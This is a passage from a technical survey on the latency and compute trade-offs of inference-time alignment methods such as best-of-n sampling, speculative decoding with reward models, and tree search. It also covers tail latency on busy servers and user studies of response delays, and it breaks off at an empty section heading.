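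Sun and colleagues tested early pruning on AlpacaFarm's prompts with one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU than the A100. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the same reward at similar latency. One GPU could hold 120 samples, so this corresponds to 1,920 to 3,840 samples.

The latency comparison is rough. Their machine did not have 32 GPUs, so for large n they ran best-of-n several times on eight GPUs and combined the results. They also wrote efficient software for their method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function. To calculate the speedup, they multiply best-of-n's time by the number of GPUs, so the figure measures saved computation, not a shorter wait.

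A second experiment shows that the software may have affected the timings. Sun and colleagues replaced the reward with the average log-probability of the text, which is close to the goal of ordinary beam search. Speculative Rejection found more probable text than best-of-3,840 did for two of the three models and nearly matched it for the third. On a single GPU, it took less than half as long as best-of-120 with Mistral-7B but more than twice as long with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the Mistral result to an inefficiency in the standard library.

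They also measured win rates against best-of-120, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each cell gives the plain win rate followed by the length-controlled one.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% / 61.8% | 58.9% / 59.9% | 50.5% / 53.1% | 56.9% / 58.3% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% / 77.2% | 59.2% / 57.9% | 53.4% / 54.0% | 62.9% / 63.0% |
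| Speculative Rejection | 69.4% / 73.3% | 73.6% / 77.9% | 55.5% / 58.8% | 66.2% / 70.0% |

Best-of-3,840 would have beaten best-of-120 about 97% of the time if the reward model that selected the responses had also judged them, because best-of-3,840 supplied 3,840 of the 3,960 combined responses. GPT-4 Turbo preferred best-of-3,840 only 63% of the time. The gain was smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three models already aligned by its developers through fine-tuning. It also tends to write shorter responses, which give fewer chances to prune.

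For Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection did much better than best-of-3,840, which is odd because it is supposed to approximate best-of-n with a large n. Length may be part of the explanation. Length control raised Speculative Rejection's win rate for all three models, which suggests that its responses were shorter than those of best-of-120. The method may favour short responses because some are already complete at a pruning round and get their full score, while longer ones are unfinished and may score lower than they eventually would. This would offset the tendency of many reward models to score long responses higher.

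### Accepting a small model's steps by reward

A small draft model can also save time by writing text for a larger target model. In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model writes a few tokens and the target model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the draft model's bias. In theory, the output has the same distribution as the target model's, so this method reduces latency without changing the win rate.

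In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring exact agreement is wasteful because it rejects good text that the target model would have worded differently. Their draft model writes a whole reasoning step, ending at a blank line, and a process reward model scores it between 0 and 1. The system keeps the step if it scores at least 0.7. Otherwise the target model writes a new step, which the system accepts without a further check.

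The resulting distribution is a mixture. Let $P_m$ be the draft model's distribution over next steps, $P_M$ the target model's, and $\omega(y)$ equal to 1 if step y passes the threshold and 0 if it fails. Then

$$P(y)=\omega(y)\,P_m(y)+\nu\,P_M(y),\qquad \nu=1-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_m}[\omega(y)].$$

The weight ν is the share of draft steps that fail. If 60% of the draft model's steps are good, 90% of the target model's are, and the scorer recognises good steps perfectly, the system produces a good step 60% + 40% × 90% = 96% of the time, more often than the target model alone. The gain depends on the scorer, since every bad step it accepts stays in the response. Liao and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold gives the highest expected reward for a given limit on how often the target model may replace a draft step.

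Researchers tested a method that pairs a 7-billion-parameter draft model with a 72-billion-parameter target model on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 71.8% for the target model alone and 68.5% for best-of-64 sampling from the draft model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method used nearly 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations than the target model alone. With a smaller pair of models, the draft model solved 48% of the MATH500 problems without help from the target, including 84% of the easiest and 19% of the hardest.

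Liao and colleagues also report higher accuracy on MATH500 than reward-guided beam search, 82.6% compared with 78.2%. But their system could use a 7-billion-parameter target model, while beam search had only a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring time, and these counts may not reflect decoding speed, which is usually limited by reading weights from memory.

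Their one preference test went less well. They used AlpacaEval 2 with an ordinary reward model because they knew of no process reward model for general text. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the draft model had a win rate of 7.1%, the target model 24.5% and the combined system 18.9%. The combined system therefore kept about two-thirds of the target model's advantage over the draft model, while the draft model wrote 65% of the tokens. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the combined system would beat the target model in about 42% of comparisons. Liao and colleagues had barely tuned the acceptance threshold, so a better result may be possible.

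### Correcting for the draft model's habits

A reward threshold alone gives no guarantee that the text will resemble the target model's. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, add a correction. The draft model writes n candidates for the next step, and the target model computes how probable it finds each one, which takes a single parallel pass. Each candidate then gets an adjusted reward:

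$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_B(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_B$ is the target model and $\pi_S$ the draft model. The system picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\tilde r}$ and keeps it if its adjusted reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise the target model writes n candidates of its own, and the system chooses among them by ordinary reward in the same softened way.

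The correction works because multiplying the draft model's probability by $e^{\beta\tilde r}$ gives $\pi_B(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, which is, up to a constant, the target model's optimal policy under a KL penalty. With enough candidates, the method without its fallback therefore samples from nearly the same distribution as a perfectly trained policy. But the number of candidates, n, that the theorem requires grows with $e^{2\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At the β of 20 used in the experiments, guaranteeing a KL divergence of at most 1 would take more than 10¹⁷ candidates, so the evidence for small n is experimental.

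The correction can also reject good steps. If the target model gives each token in a 40-token step 78% of the probability that the draft model does, the log ratio is about −10. A step with a reward of 0.9 then has an adjusted reward of 0.4 and fails. Geuter and colleagues show an example in which the system rejected a correct step because the target model would have phrased it very differently.

The test measured the mean time per reasoning step and the mean number of steps on five reasoning benchmarks. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of seconds per problem. The baseline applies the same softened best-of-n selection to steps generated by the target model alone.

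| Candidates per step | Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B) on H100s: guided | Same: target only | Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B) on A100s: guided | Same: target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 s | 5.8 s | 15 s | 21 s |
| 16 | 8.2 s | 9.9 s | 33 s | 45 s |
| 64 | 21 s | 21 s | 94 s | 120 s |
| 256 | 75 s | 65 s | not reported | not reported |

Geuter and colleagues report the largest time saving, 28%. With the 7-billion-parameter target, the advantage disappears at 64 candidates. At 256, the guided method takes longer because it writes more steps per problem, although each step is slightly faster (5.80 seconds against 5.88). Scoring takes up much of the time when there are many candidates, and a draft model doesn't speed up the scorer.

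Guided Speculative Inference was more accurate than Liao and colleagues' method, which accepted 95% to 98% of draft steps at 4 and 16 candidates and so differed little from using the draft model alone. With Qwen3 and 16 candidates, Guided Speculative Inference was about 3% less accurate, in relative terms, than the target-only baseline. Geuter and colleagues did not time ordinary speculative decoding because it scales poorly to large batches, but it would have been a useful comparison for four candidates or fewer.

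A draft model that shortens the average wait can still lengthen it on hard problems. After a rejection, the user waits for the draft candidates and their scores, and then for the target model's candidates. With Qwen3 and four candidates, the mean step took 0.56 seconds and the system rejected 12% of steps, while a step written by the target model alone took 0.83 seconds. An accepted step must then have taken about 0.46 seconds and a rejected one about 1.29. On any problem where the system rejects more than about 45% of steps, the user would wait longer than with no draft model, so the slowest requests may gain nothing from this method.

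### Starting with the large model

*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this waste by reversing the order. The target model writes first, and the draft model takes over once a candidate's reward passes a threshold. In a preliminary experiment, the target model wrote the first eight steps of each solution. When those steps had a high reward, the draft model finished the solution correctly almost as often as the target model did, but when the reward was low, it almost never succeeded.

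Like Guided Speculative Inference, SPECS generates n candidates at each step and selects one with a score that combines reward and the target model's probability. Cemri and colleagues prove that the output approaches the same KL-regularized optimum as n grows, if the process reward model is ideal. Their bound also contains the factor $e^{2\beta}$ for rewards up to 1. They set β to 100 or more, which makes the bound too loose to be useful at realistic n.

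The draft model, the target model and the scorer ran on separate A100s in this comparison of SPECS with beam search by the target model. Each cell gives accuracy and the mean time per problem, with 16 candidates per step.

| Problems | Qwen2.5: beam search | Qwen2.5: SPECS | Llama 3: beam search | Llama 3: SPECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 68.3%, 35.0 s | 68.3%, 28.8 s | 32.5%, 32.1 s | 36.3%, 44.2 s |
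| MATH500 | 75.5%, 21.3 s | 81.0%, 15.8 s | 39.0%, 18.9 s | 44.0%, 22.9 s |
| OlympiadBench | 43.7%, 25.4 s | 44.0%, 24.6 s | 22.0%, 30.1 s | 20.0%, 31.7 s |

Cemri and colleagues summarise the latency saving from SPECS as up to about 18%, though it works out to 26% from the MATH500 figures for Qwen. With Llama models, SPECS was slower than beam search at every number of candidates on all three benchmarks. The target model generated between 78% and 98% of the steps in these Llama tests, so the draft model could save little time.

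The accuracies are imprecise because the test sets are small. AMC23 has only 40 problems, and Cemri and colleagues used 100 problems for each of the other two benchmarks. They chose the settings for AMC23 on the same problems they used for the test, but tuned on separate problems for the other two.

Starting with the target model reduced the time per problem. A variant that started with the draft model was about as accurate, but with four candidates it took 18.5 seconds per problem on AMC23 instead of 14.8, and 13.0 seconds on MATH500 instead of 9.8. Starting with the target model probably helps most on hard problems, since the system doesn't spend time on drafts it will reject, but Cemri and colleagues do not report times by difficulty.

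### Preference, correctness and time

The studies differ in what they count as quality and in what they compare against.

| Study | Task | Quality measure | Hardware | Baseline | Main result | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, router | Competition mathematics | Correct answers | One A100 | Fixed strategies, including beam search | Nearly 50% correct at about 40 s | Mean |
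| Sun and colleagues | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reward; GPT-4 Turbo's preference | One H100; more for the baseline | Best-of-n, n = 120 to 3,840 | Reward equal to best-of-n on 16–32 GPUs; 66.2% win rate over best-of-120 | Mean |
| Liao and colleagues, reasoning | Six mathematics and science benchmarks | Correct answers | A100s | 72B target model | 72.7% against 71.8% | None; arithmetic operations only |
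| Liao and colleagues, instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | Preference over GPT-4 Turbo | A100s | 8B target model | 18.9% against 24.5% | None |
| Geuter and colleagues | Five reasoning benchmarks | Correct answers | One GPU per model | Softened best-of-n from the target model | Up to 28% less time, usually with slightly lower accuracy | Mean |
| Cemri and colleagues | Three mathematics benchmarks and one in science | Correct answers | Three A100s | Beam search by the target model | Faster with Qwen, slower with Llama on mathematics | Mean |

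None of these results includes a p95 or p99 latency. The draft-model methods also use an extra GPU, which could otherwise serve more requests.

The timing results should carry over to preference tasks fairly well, because the time needed to draft, score and replace a step depends on its length and the size of the models, not on the scoring criterion. The quality results are less transferable. A wrong step in a proof usually makes the answer wrong, which gives a process reward model a definite error to detect. What makes people prefer one piece of advice to another may not appear until the end, and the prefix scorers in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments were much less reliable on preferences than on length. In the two preference tests, Speculative Rejection improved on a strong version of best-of-n, while reward-guided speculative decoding did worse than running the larger model alone.

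The methods also differ in how soon a user could see the first text. Reward-guided speculative decoding, Guided Speculative Inference and SPECS choose one step at a time, so they could stream each step as soon as it is chosen. Speculative Rejection must finish its last surviving responses before choosing one, so the user would wait about as long for the first word as with best-of-n.

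## Tail latency on busy servers

In most of the timed tests described so far, each method had one or more processors to itself. On a shared server, every extra sample takes capacity that other users' requests need. A method that is fast when run alone can become slow for everyone, and the slowest few per cent of requests are delayed most.

### Batches and queues

Modern serving programs use continuous batching. After each decode step, or every few steps, they replace finished responses in the batch with waiting ones, so a short response doesn't have to wait for a long one that started at the same time. Memory limits the size of the batch, because each response has stored state. Samples for the same prompt can share the prompt's stored state, but each needs its own space for the text it adds. When the batch is full, new responses wait in a queue.

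Jacobson and colleagues describe two ways load raises latency. Decoding more responses together can lengthen each step, which raises the time per output token. A full server also makes new requests wait, which raises the time to first token. Both can slow best-of-n. If the server has room for only some of the n samples, the rest start late, and in the worst case the total wait approaches the sum of the decoding times instead of the longest one.

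A standard queueing model shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Suppose a server can decode 64 responses at once, which is enough for 64 ordinary requests or four best-of-16 requests. Requests arrive at random, and each takes 10 seconds on average once it starts, with exponentially distributed times. The server can then finish at most 0.4 best-of-16 requests per second. If λ requests arrive per second and $C$ is the probability that a request has to queue at all, then

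$$\Pr(\text{time in queue}>t)=C\,e^{-(0.4-\lambda)t}.$$

| Best-of-16 requests per second | Capacity in use | Mean time in queue | p99 time in queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.9 s | 14 s |
| 0.30 | 75% | 5 s | 39 s |
| 0.36 | 90% | 20 s | 109 s |

Raising traffic by 20%, from 0.30 to 0.36 requests per second, almost triples the p99. A service that wrote one response per request would hardly ever have a queue at these rates, since it would reach 90% of capacity only at 5.76 requests per second.

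At 0.36 requests per second, switching from best-of-16 to best-of-8 cuts the p99 time in queue from 109 seconds to about 3 seconds, while lowering the win-rate bound only from 94% to 89%. A fixed n is therefore a poor choice for a service whose traffic varies.

### Drawing a second batch only when it is worth the wait

Jacobson and colleagues' two-batch rule, described earlier, draws a second batch only if the expected gain in win rate outweighs the predicted extra time. The rule predicts this time from how long the first batch took, so it adjusts to the load without measuring it directly.

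If the best response so far has rank $u$, the formula given earlier for the expected gain from $N$ more responses can be rearranged as

$$\frac{N}{N+1}-u+\frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

With $u=0.9$ and $N=16$, this is 0.941 − 0.9 + 0.010, or about 0.051, so sixteen more responses would raise the expected win rate by about 5.1 percentage points.

The operator chooses how many points of win rate to deduct for each response and each second of waiting. Suppose the rule deducts 0.1 points per response and 0.5 points per second. Sixteen responses then use 1.6 points, which leaves 3.5 points, or 7 seconds of waiting. The rule therefore draws the batch if the forecast is 5 seconds and stops if it is 10. As the forecast rises from 5 seconds to 10, the rank at which the rule accepts the first batch's best response falls from about 0.91 to 0.88. The full rule also sets $N$ to the batch size with the largest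 gain after deductions.

In practice nobody knows $u$, because it depends on responses the model hasn't generated. A simple estimate from the first batch's scores tends to be too high, so the rule would stop too often. Jacobson and colleagues correct for this with a regression trained on other prompts, which predicts a distribution for $u$ instead of a single value.

The rule was tested in a simulation, not on a live server. The simulation covered 24 combinations of four language models, three reward models and two prompt datasets, with 960 stored scores for each prompt. Waiting times came from a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation was twice its mean. After the rule adjusted for batch size, the first batch's time exactly predicted the second's. Cost was the number of responses plus the mean latency, with the latency converted into responses at a fixed rate. The savings below are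 relative to best-of-40 at equal average rank. The fixed-threshold rule is the same method without the forecast.

| Latency and batch size | Cost of one second, in responses | Saving, fixed threshold | Saving, latency-aware | Saving, latency-aware with exact ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost for waiting | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Independent | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Independent | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
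| Half fixed, half proportional | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Half fixed, half proportional | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Proportional | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Proportional | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

The best result, 28.2% against 9.9%, occurs only when latency grows in proportion to batch size and delay is heavily penalized. When latency is independent of batch size, a small second batch takes as long as a large one. If delay is also heavily penalized, the rule almost never draws a second batch and behaves like ordinary best-of-n. Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to fall between the two extremes, where the saving was only 2.6%. The last column suggests that much of the possible saving is lost to poor estimates of $u$.

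The simulation measured only mean latency, so none of these figures is a tail latency. The rule should produce a shorter tail than a fixed threshold because it avoids adding a second slow batch to the first, but this was not measured. The simulation also assumed that requests using the rule are a small share of the traffic. If most requests used it, their decisions would themselves determine the load. The rule also draws fewer samples at busy times, so a user can expect a slightly worse response to the same prompt at a busy hour than at a quiet one, which Jacobson and colleagues mention as a possible fairness problem.

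### Moving samples from easy prompts to hard ones

Another way to save computation is to share a fixed budget among several prompts. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) introduced a method, now usually called AdaBoN, that does this in two rounds. In the first, the model writes the same small number of responses to every prompt, and the software uses their scores to estimate each prompt's distribution of rewards. The software then assigns the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt whose expected best reward would rise the most. The model writes all of these samples in a second parallel round.

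The paper's introductory example has two prompts and 50 samples. Each response to the first prompt is good with probability 0.95, and each response to the second with probability 0.05. Splitting the samples evenly produces 1.72 good final responses on average. If the first 20 samples are split evenly and the other 30 go to whichever prompt still lacks a good response, the average rises to 1.87, because the second prompt can get up to 40 tries.

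On AlpacaEval prompts, with 12 pairs of language and reward models, AdaBoN beat an even split of the same budget and was competitive with even splits of a budget 20% larger. Raman and colleagues limited it to two rounds because each further round would add latency.

Jacobson and colleagues object that AdaBoN doesn't help when there is only one prompt. With no other prompt to take samples from or give them to, it always uses the whole remaining budget on a second batch. It generates as many responses as best-of-n but takes twice as long when latency doesn't depend on batch size. On a server so full that it decodes samples in turn, two half-sized batches would take about as long as one full batch, but quality still wouldn't improve.

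The objection matters for online services, where requests arrive separately. A server could pool prompts from different users, but it would have to finish the first round for every prompt before starting the second round for any, so each user would wait for the slowest prompt in the pool. Raman and colleagues instead had in mind a small model on a personal device, working through a few prompts with many samples each.

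### Tree search and beam search under load

The most direct p99 measurements come from mathematical reasoning. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions. Each round, or rollout, follows a promising branch, extends it to a complete solution and updates the branch's statistics using scores from a process reward model. Because the next rollout uses those statistics to choose its path, tree search wastes fewer tokens than beam search, but its rollouts normally have to run one after another.

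Kim and colleagues ran both methods on vLLM with four H100 processors, two for the language model and two for the reward model, and varied how often requests arrived. Beam search had the highest p99 latency at every request rate. They attribute this to decoding computation that grows with the square of the number of beams, which lets one request occupy much of the processor while others queue.

A common way to shorten tree search is to stop as soon as a solution scores above a threshold. This speeds up easy problems but does little for the tail. Suppose each rollout takes 5 seconds and the limit is 32 rollouts. If 95% of problems reach the threshold after four rollouts and 5% never do, stopping early cuts the median from 160 seconds to 20, but the p99 stays at 160. On a busy server, the p99 also falls somewhat because easy requests finish sooner, which shortens the queue for hard ones.

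Kim and colleagues therefore also stop searches that seem unlikely to succeed. They score a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, none of which is above 1, so adding a step can never raise the product. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the product is 0.29, and no further steps can raise it to a threshold of 0.3. When every open branch is below the threshold, further search can't succeed. This strict test stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH500. A looser version, which ignores branches whose first step scored badly, stops more searches but might occasionally stop one that could have solved the problem.

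The full system uses the freed capacity to run parallel rollouts for other searches. It prioritises requests that have waited a long time or whose best score is within 10% of the threshold. The p99 figures below are approximate averages relative to plain tree search, calculated from the reported speedups.

| Method | p99 latency | MATH500 accuracy, Llama 8B | MATH500 accuracy, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
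| Beam search, stopping on success | 1.64 | 72.9% | 87.1% |
| Plain tree search | 1.00 | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Tree search, stopping on success | 0.72 | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| Also stopping hopeless searches | 0.67 | not reported | not reported |
| Also running parallel rollouts | 0.63 | 74.8% | 87.6% |

The headline claim of a p99 up to 2.83 times lower than plain tree search is well above these averages. In one of the four combinations of model and dataset, parallel rollouts lowered throughput by a fifth and slightly raised the p99, because most problems needed only a few rollouts and the extra ones interfered with other requests.

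The test for hopeless searches would be hard to transfer to human preferences because it relies on a score that can only fall as the text gets longer. Scores from ordinary reward models can also rise, as the refusal's score did in the bank-account example from the tests of early pruning.

### Starting the next step before the scores are in

Beam search leaves candidates idle at each step while the longest one finishes. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this idle time for one request at a time and found that it took up a median of 20% to 55% of the total, with the largest shares on the hardest problems. Speculative search uses this time by letting a candidate that finishes its step early start the next one, on the assumption that it will survive the selection. If it doesn't, the system discards the extra text.

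Generating text that is later discarded adds little delay on a quiet server, where the processor would otherwise be idle, but on a busy one it takes processor time from other users' requests. With a beam size of 4 and a 3-billion-parameter language model, speculation raised the average number of active candidates per request from about three to about six. It also made two to three times as many calls to the reward model, in small batches that used the processor inefficiently and kept interrupting generation. Simple speculative search was much faster than plain beam search with few concurrent requests, but slower with more than eight.

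FastTTS, an earlier system designed for small devices, limits the waste by expanding promising candidates more than others and by grouping reward-model calls within each request. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it had lower latency than plain beam search, though the advantage shrank as requests arrived faster. It was slower with larger beams or a 7-billion-parameter model. Jeong and colleagues had to write their own version of FastTTS because the published code handles only one request at a time, and they left out two techniques meant for machines with very little memory.

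Their own system, SpecScale, keeps the speculation but removes much of the extra work in three ways.

- It drops a candidate as soon as enough others have outscored it, since it can no longer survive the selection. It also moves on once enough candidates have a perfect score.
- It runs the model once for candidates whose text is still identical and separates them only when they draw different tokens. Between 25% and 50% of tokens were shared in this way.
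- It collects reward-model calls from different requests into batches of about 2,048 tokens, unless that would hold up a candidate for too long.

With the 7-billion-parameter model and a beam size of 32, SpecScale took about 195 milliseconds per output token, compared with 330 for plain beam search. With a beam size of 4 and a latency of about 75 milliseconds per token, it could handle 1.6 requests per second, twice as many as FastTTS. Accuracy stayed close to that of plain beam search. These latencies are averages, and Jeong and colleagues do not report a p99. The gains were smaller with Llama models, which received fewer perfect scores. A preference reward model usually has no perfect score, so the shortcut that relies on one would not be available.

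### Not waiting for the slowest samples

If the longest of several samples causes much of the tail, the system can start more samples than it needs and stop when enough have finished. Let $F(t)$ again be the probability that one response ends within t tokens. The probability that at least M of N responses do so is

$$\sum_{i=M}^{N}\binom{N}{i}F(t)^i\,(1-F(t))^{N-i}.$$

In the earlier lognormal example, waiting for all four samples to finish takes a median of 550 tokens and a p99 of 1,620. Starting eight samples and stopping once four have finished lowers the median to about 270 and the p99 to about 500. At 20 milliseconds per token, the p99 falls from 32 seconds to 10. Both approaches choose among four finished responses, but the faster one uses twice as many batch slots while it runs.

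*Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a serving system called SART, tested on eight H100s with reasoning models of 14 and 70 billion parameters. By default, SART starts N samples, stops when half have finished, and returns the one that a process reward model scores highest. With the smaller model, using four or eight samples instead of one or two raised the median and 90th percentile latency but made the 97th and 99th percentiles much lower. A reasoning model sometimes gets stuck in an extremely long chain of thought, and a system running several samples can abandon the stuck ones.

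In a test with the 70-billion-parameter model, stopping early shortened the responses, but the extra samples lengthened the queue and cancelled most of the gain. SART therefore also scores unfinished samples every 400 tokens and drops weak ones. Until the first sample finishes, it drops only those that score below 0.5, and at most half of them. After that, it drops any that score below the finished one. With eight samples, SART was on average twice as fast as generating a single response and 15.7 times as fast as waiting for all eight and taking a majority vote. Its accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points below the majority vote's. Total latency was still higher with eight samples than with four, because the longer queue outweighed the faster generation.

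On reasoning problems, returning an answer that finishes early can even improve quality. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 answers per question with four reasoning models. On competition mathematics, the shortest answer to a question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. A majority vote among the first three answers to finish was usually at least as accurate as a vote among all the samples, and up to 33% faster. Taking only the first answer was less reliable. For three of the four models, a vote among all the samples overtook it in accuracy as the number of samples grew. The timings assume that all samples can run in parallel, which may not be possible on a busy server.

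Returning the first sample to finish works only if correct answers tend to be shorter. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested this method with four samples in *First Finish Search*. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it was more accurate than a majority vote on all four of their benchmarks and cut sequential tokens from 13,800 to 7,800. With DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, the method did worse than the vote on two benchmarks and tied on the other two. On one set of competition problems, it got 23.3% right, compared with 30.0% for a single ordinary response and 40.0% for the vote.

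Waiting for the first M chains of reasoning to finish works better than setting a fixed limit on length. Hard questions need longer reasoning, up to 2.9 times as many tokens in tests by Hassid and colleagues, so a fixed limit can cut off every chain for a hard question, while the first-M rule always keeps M. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) simulated several stopping rules on sets of 16 finished chains and found that a fixed limit was far worse than the others because it removed long chains whose votes would have been correct. Starting fewer chains matched or beat stopping chains when the model's confidence was low. The simulation counted tokens instead of seconds, but on a full server fewer tokens also mean a shorter queue.

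All of these tests measure correct answers, and the result may well reverse for preferences. If length is unrelated to quality, choosing the best of the first four responses to finish out of eight has a win-rate bound of 80%, compared with 89% for waiting for all eight. That loss would often be acceptable in exchange for a much shorter latency tail. The loss is larger if the reward model gives long responses higher rewards, as many do. An operator can check this before deployment by comparing length with reward among stored responses to the same prompt.

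## Deployed products and what users will wait for

Users differ in how long they will wait for a better response, and most experiments don't include users. A company that runs a chat application can observe the trade-off directly, because its users can stop typing or not return. Published evidence of this kind is scarce, and the largest laboratories rarely disclose whether their products rerank responses.

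### Best-of-n in a chat application

The most direct test comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company added best-of-n to a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. The app sampled four responses for each message.

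The reward model learned from users' behaviour instead of from paid raters. In one version, a response counted as good if the user kept the conversation going. In another, it counted as good if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different response, and a third version required both. These labels cost almost nothing to collect, and Irvine and colleagues used up to 24 million of them.

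Each version had a separate group of new users, and all the groups were followed for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

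If 10% of users without reranking were still active on day 30, a relative increase of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two versions is uncertain. The first version lengthened conversations most but retained the fewest extra users, which suggests that conversation length is a poor predictor of whether people will return. Explicit ratings were not very useful either. About 84% of them were the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

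Irvine and colleagues also varied the number of samples and, separately, added artificial delays. Compared with four samples, eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% and sixteen by 13.6%. The paper has a placeholder where the margin of error for the 13.6% figure should be. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6.1%. A two-second delay would therefore have cancelled the gain from eight samples. If the losses continued at the same rate, a delay of about four seconds would have cancelled the gain from sixteen.

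The company kept four samples as a compromise between quality, computation and latency. Computation may well have mattered most, since doubling the samples doubled it but did not necessarily add much delay.

Random assignment makes these results more trustworthy than a comparison of people who chose different products. But everyone in the test had chosen a companionship app, and the model is far weaker than current ones. A chatbot that keeps people talking also isn't necessarily good for them, or the one they would pick in a side-by-side comparison, so the retention gain can't be converted into a win rate.

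### Code completion in the editor

Delays are awkward in a code editor because the programmer can keep typing instead of waiting. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both. Over three months, 1,642 users cast only 11,604 votes on ten models, although the extension served 4.5 million suggestions.

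The slower a pair of completions arrived, the less likely users were to accept either. The extension shows nothing until both models have finished, so the slower model sets the wait, as the longest sample does in best-of-n. To shorten it, Chi and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the waiting time of each pair of models and drew fast pairs more often. The probability of drawing models i and j is

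$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{\theta_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k<l}e^{\theta_{kl}/\tau}},$$

where the software adjusts the θ values to reduce the expected wait. A larger τ makes the draw more even, so that slow pairs still get votes. A pair whose θ is higher by τ comes up about 2.7 times as often. This cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07.

Both completions appear together, so neither model can win a vote by arriving first. The ranking therefore leaves out speed, even though speed strongly affects whether programmers use a completion at all. Votes on slow pairs may also differ from other votes, because the people who wait for them are likely to be more patient or to have harder problems.

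The ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard, 0.48 with its general leaderboard, and 0.10 or lower with three automated coding benchmarks. With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even 0.62 is weak evidence of agreement. Chi and colleagues attribute the differences between rankings to the kind of work. Only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts involve filling a gap in existing code, whereas most requests in the editor do. They also found that models' win rates against one another changed much more between types of task than between programming languages.

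Their users accepted a tool slower than a commercial one in return for free access to good models. Programmers who couldn't tolerate the delay would have removed the extension, so their preferences are missing from the data.

### Experiments with deliberate delays

A longer wait can make a response seem better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of every response from GPT-4o. The text then appeared at 25 tokens per second in all three groups. Each person used the assistant for three writing or advice tasks.

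On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the responses' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also rated the responses slightly less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the system was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem.

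The other five quality ratings, including trust, didn't change with latency, and neither did the number of prompts people sent. Because the experiment tested seven ratings, the result for usefulness (p = 0.03) could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues also paid participants to finish, which gave them a reason to stay. Still, best-of-n adds a similar wait before the first word, and the experiment suggests that several seconds of such delay need not make a response seem worse to someone with a substantial task.

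People seem to be less tolerant of delays when they talk with a virtual character. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports a study of 54 people in which longer delays increased discomfort and lowered engagement, the agent's perceived competence and people's willingness to interact with it again. People probably apply the norms of human conversation, in which a long pause is awkward, to the character.

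### When people stop asking

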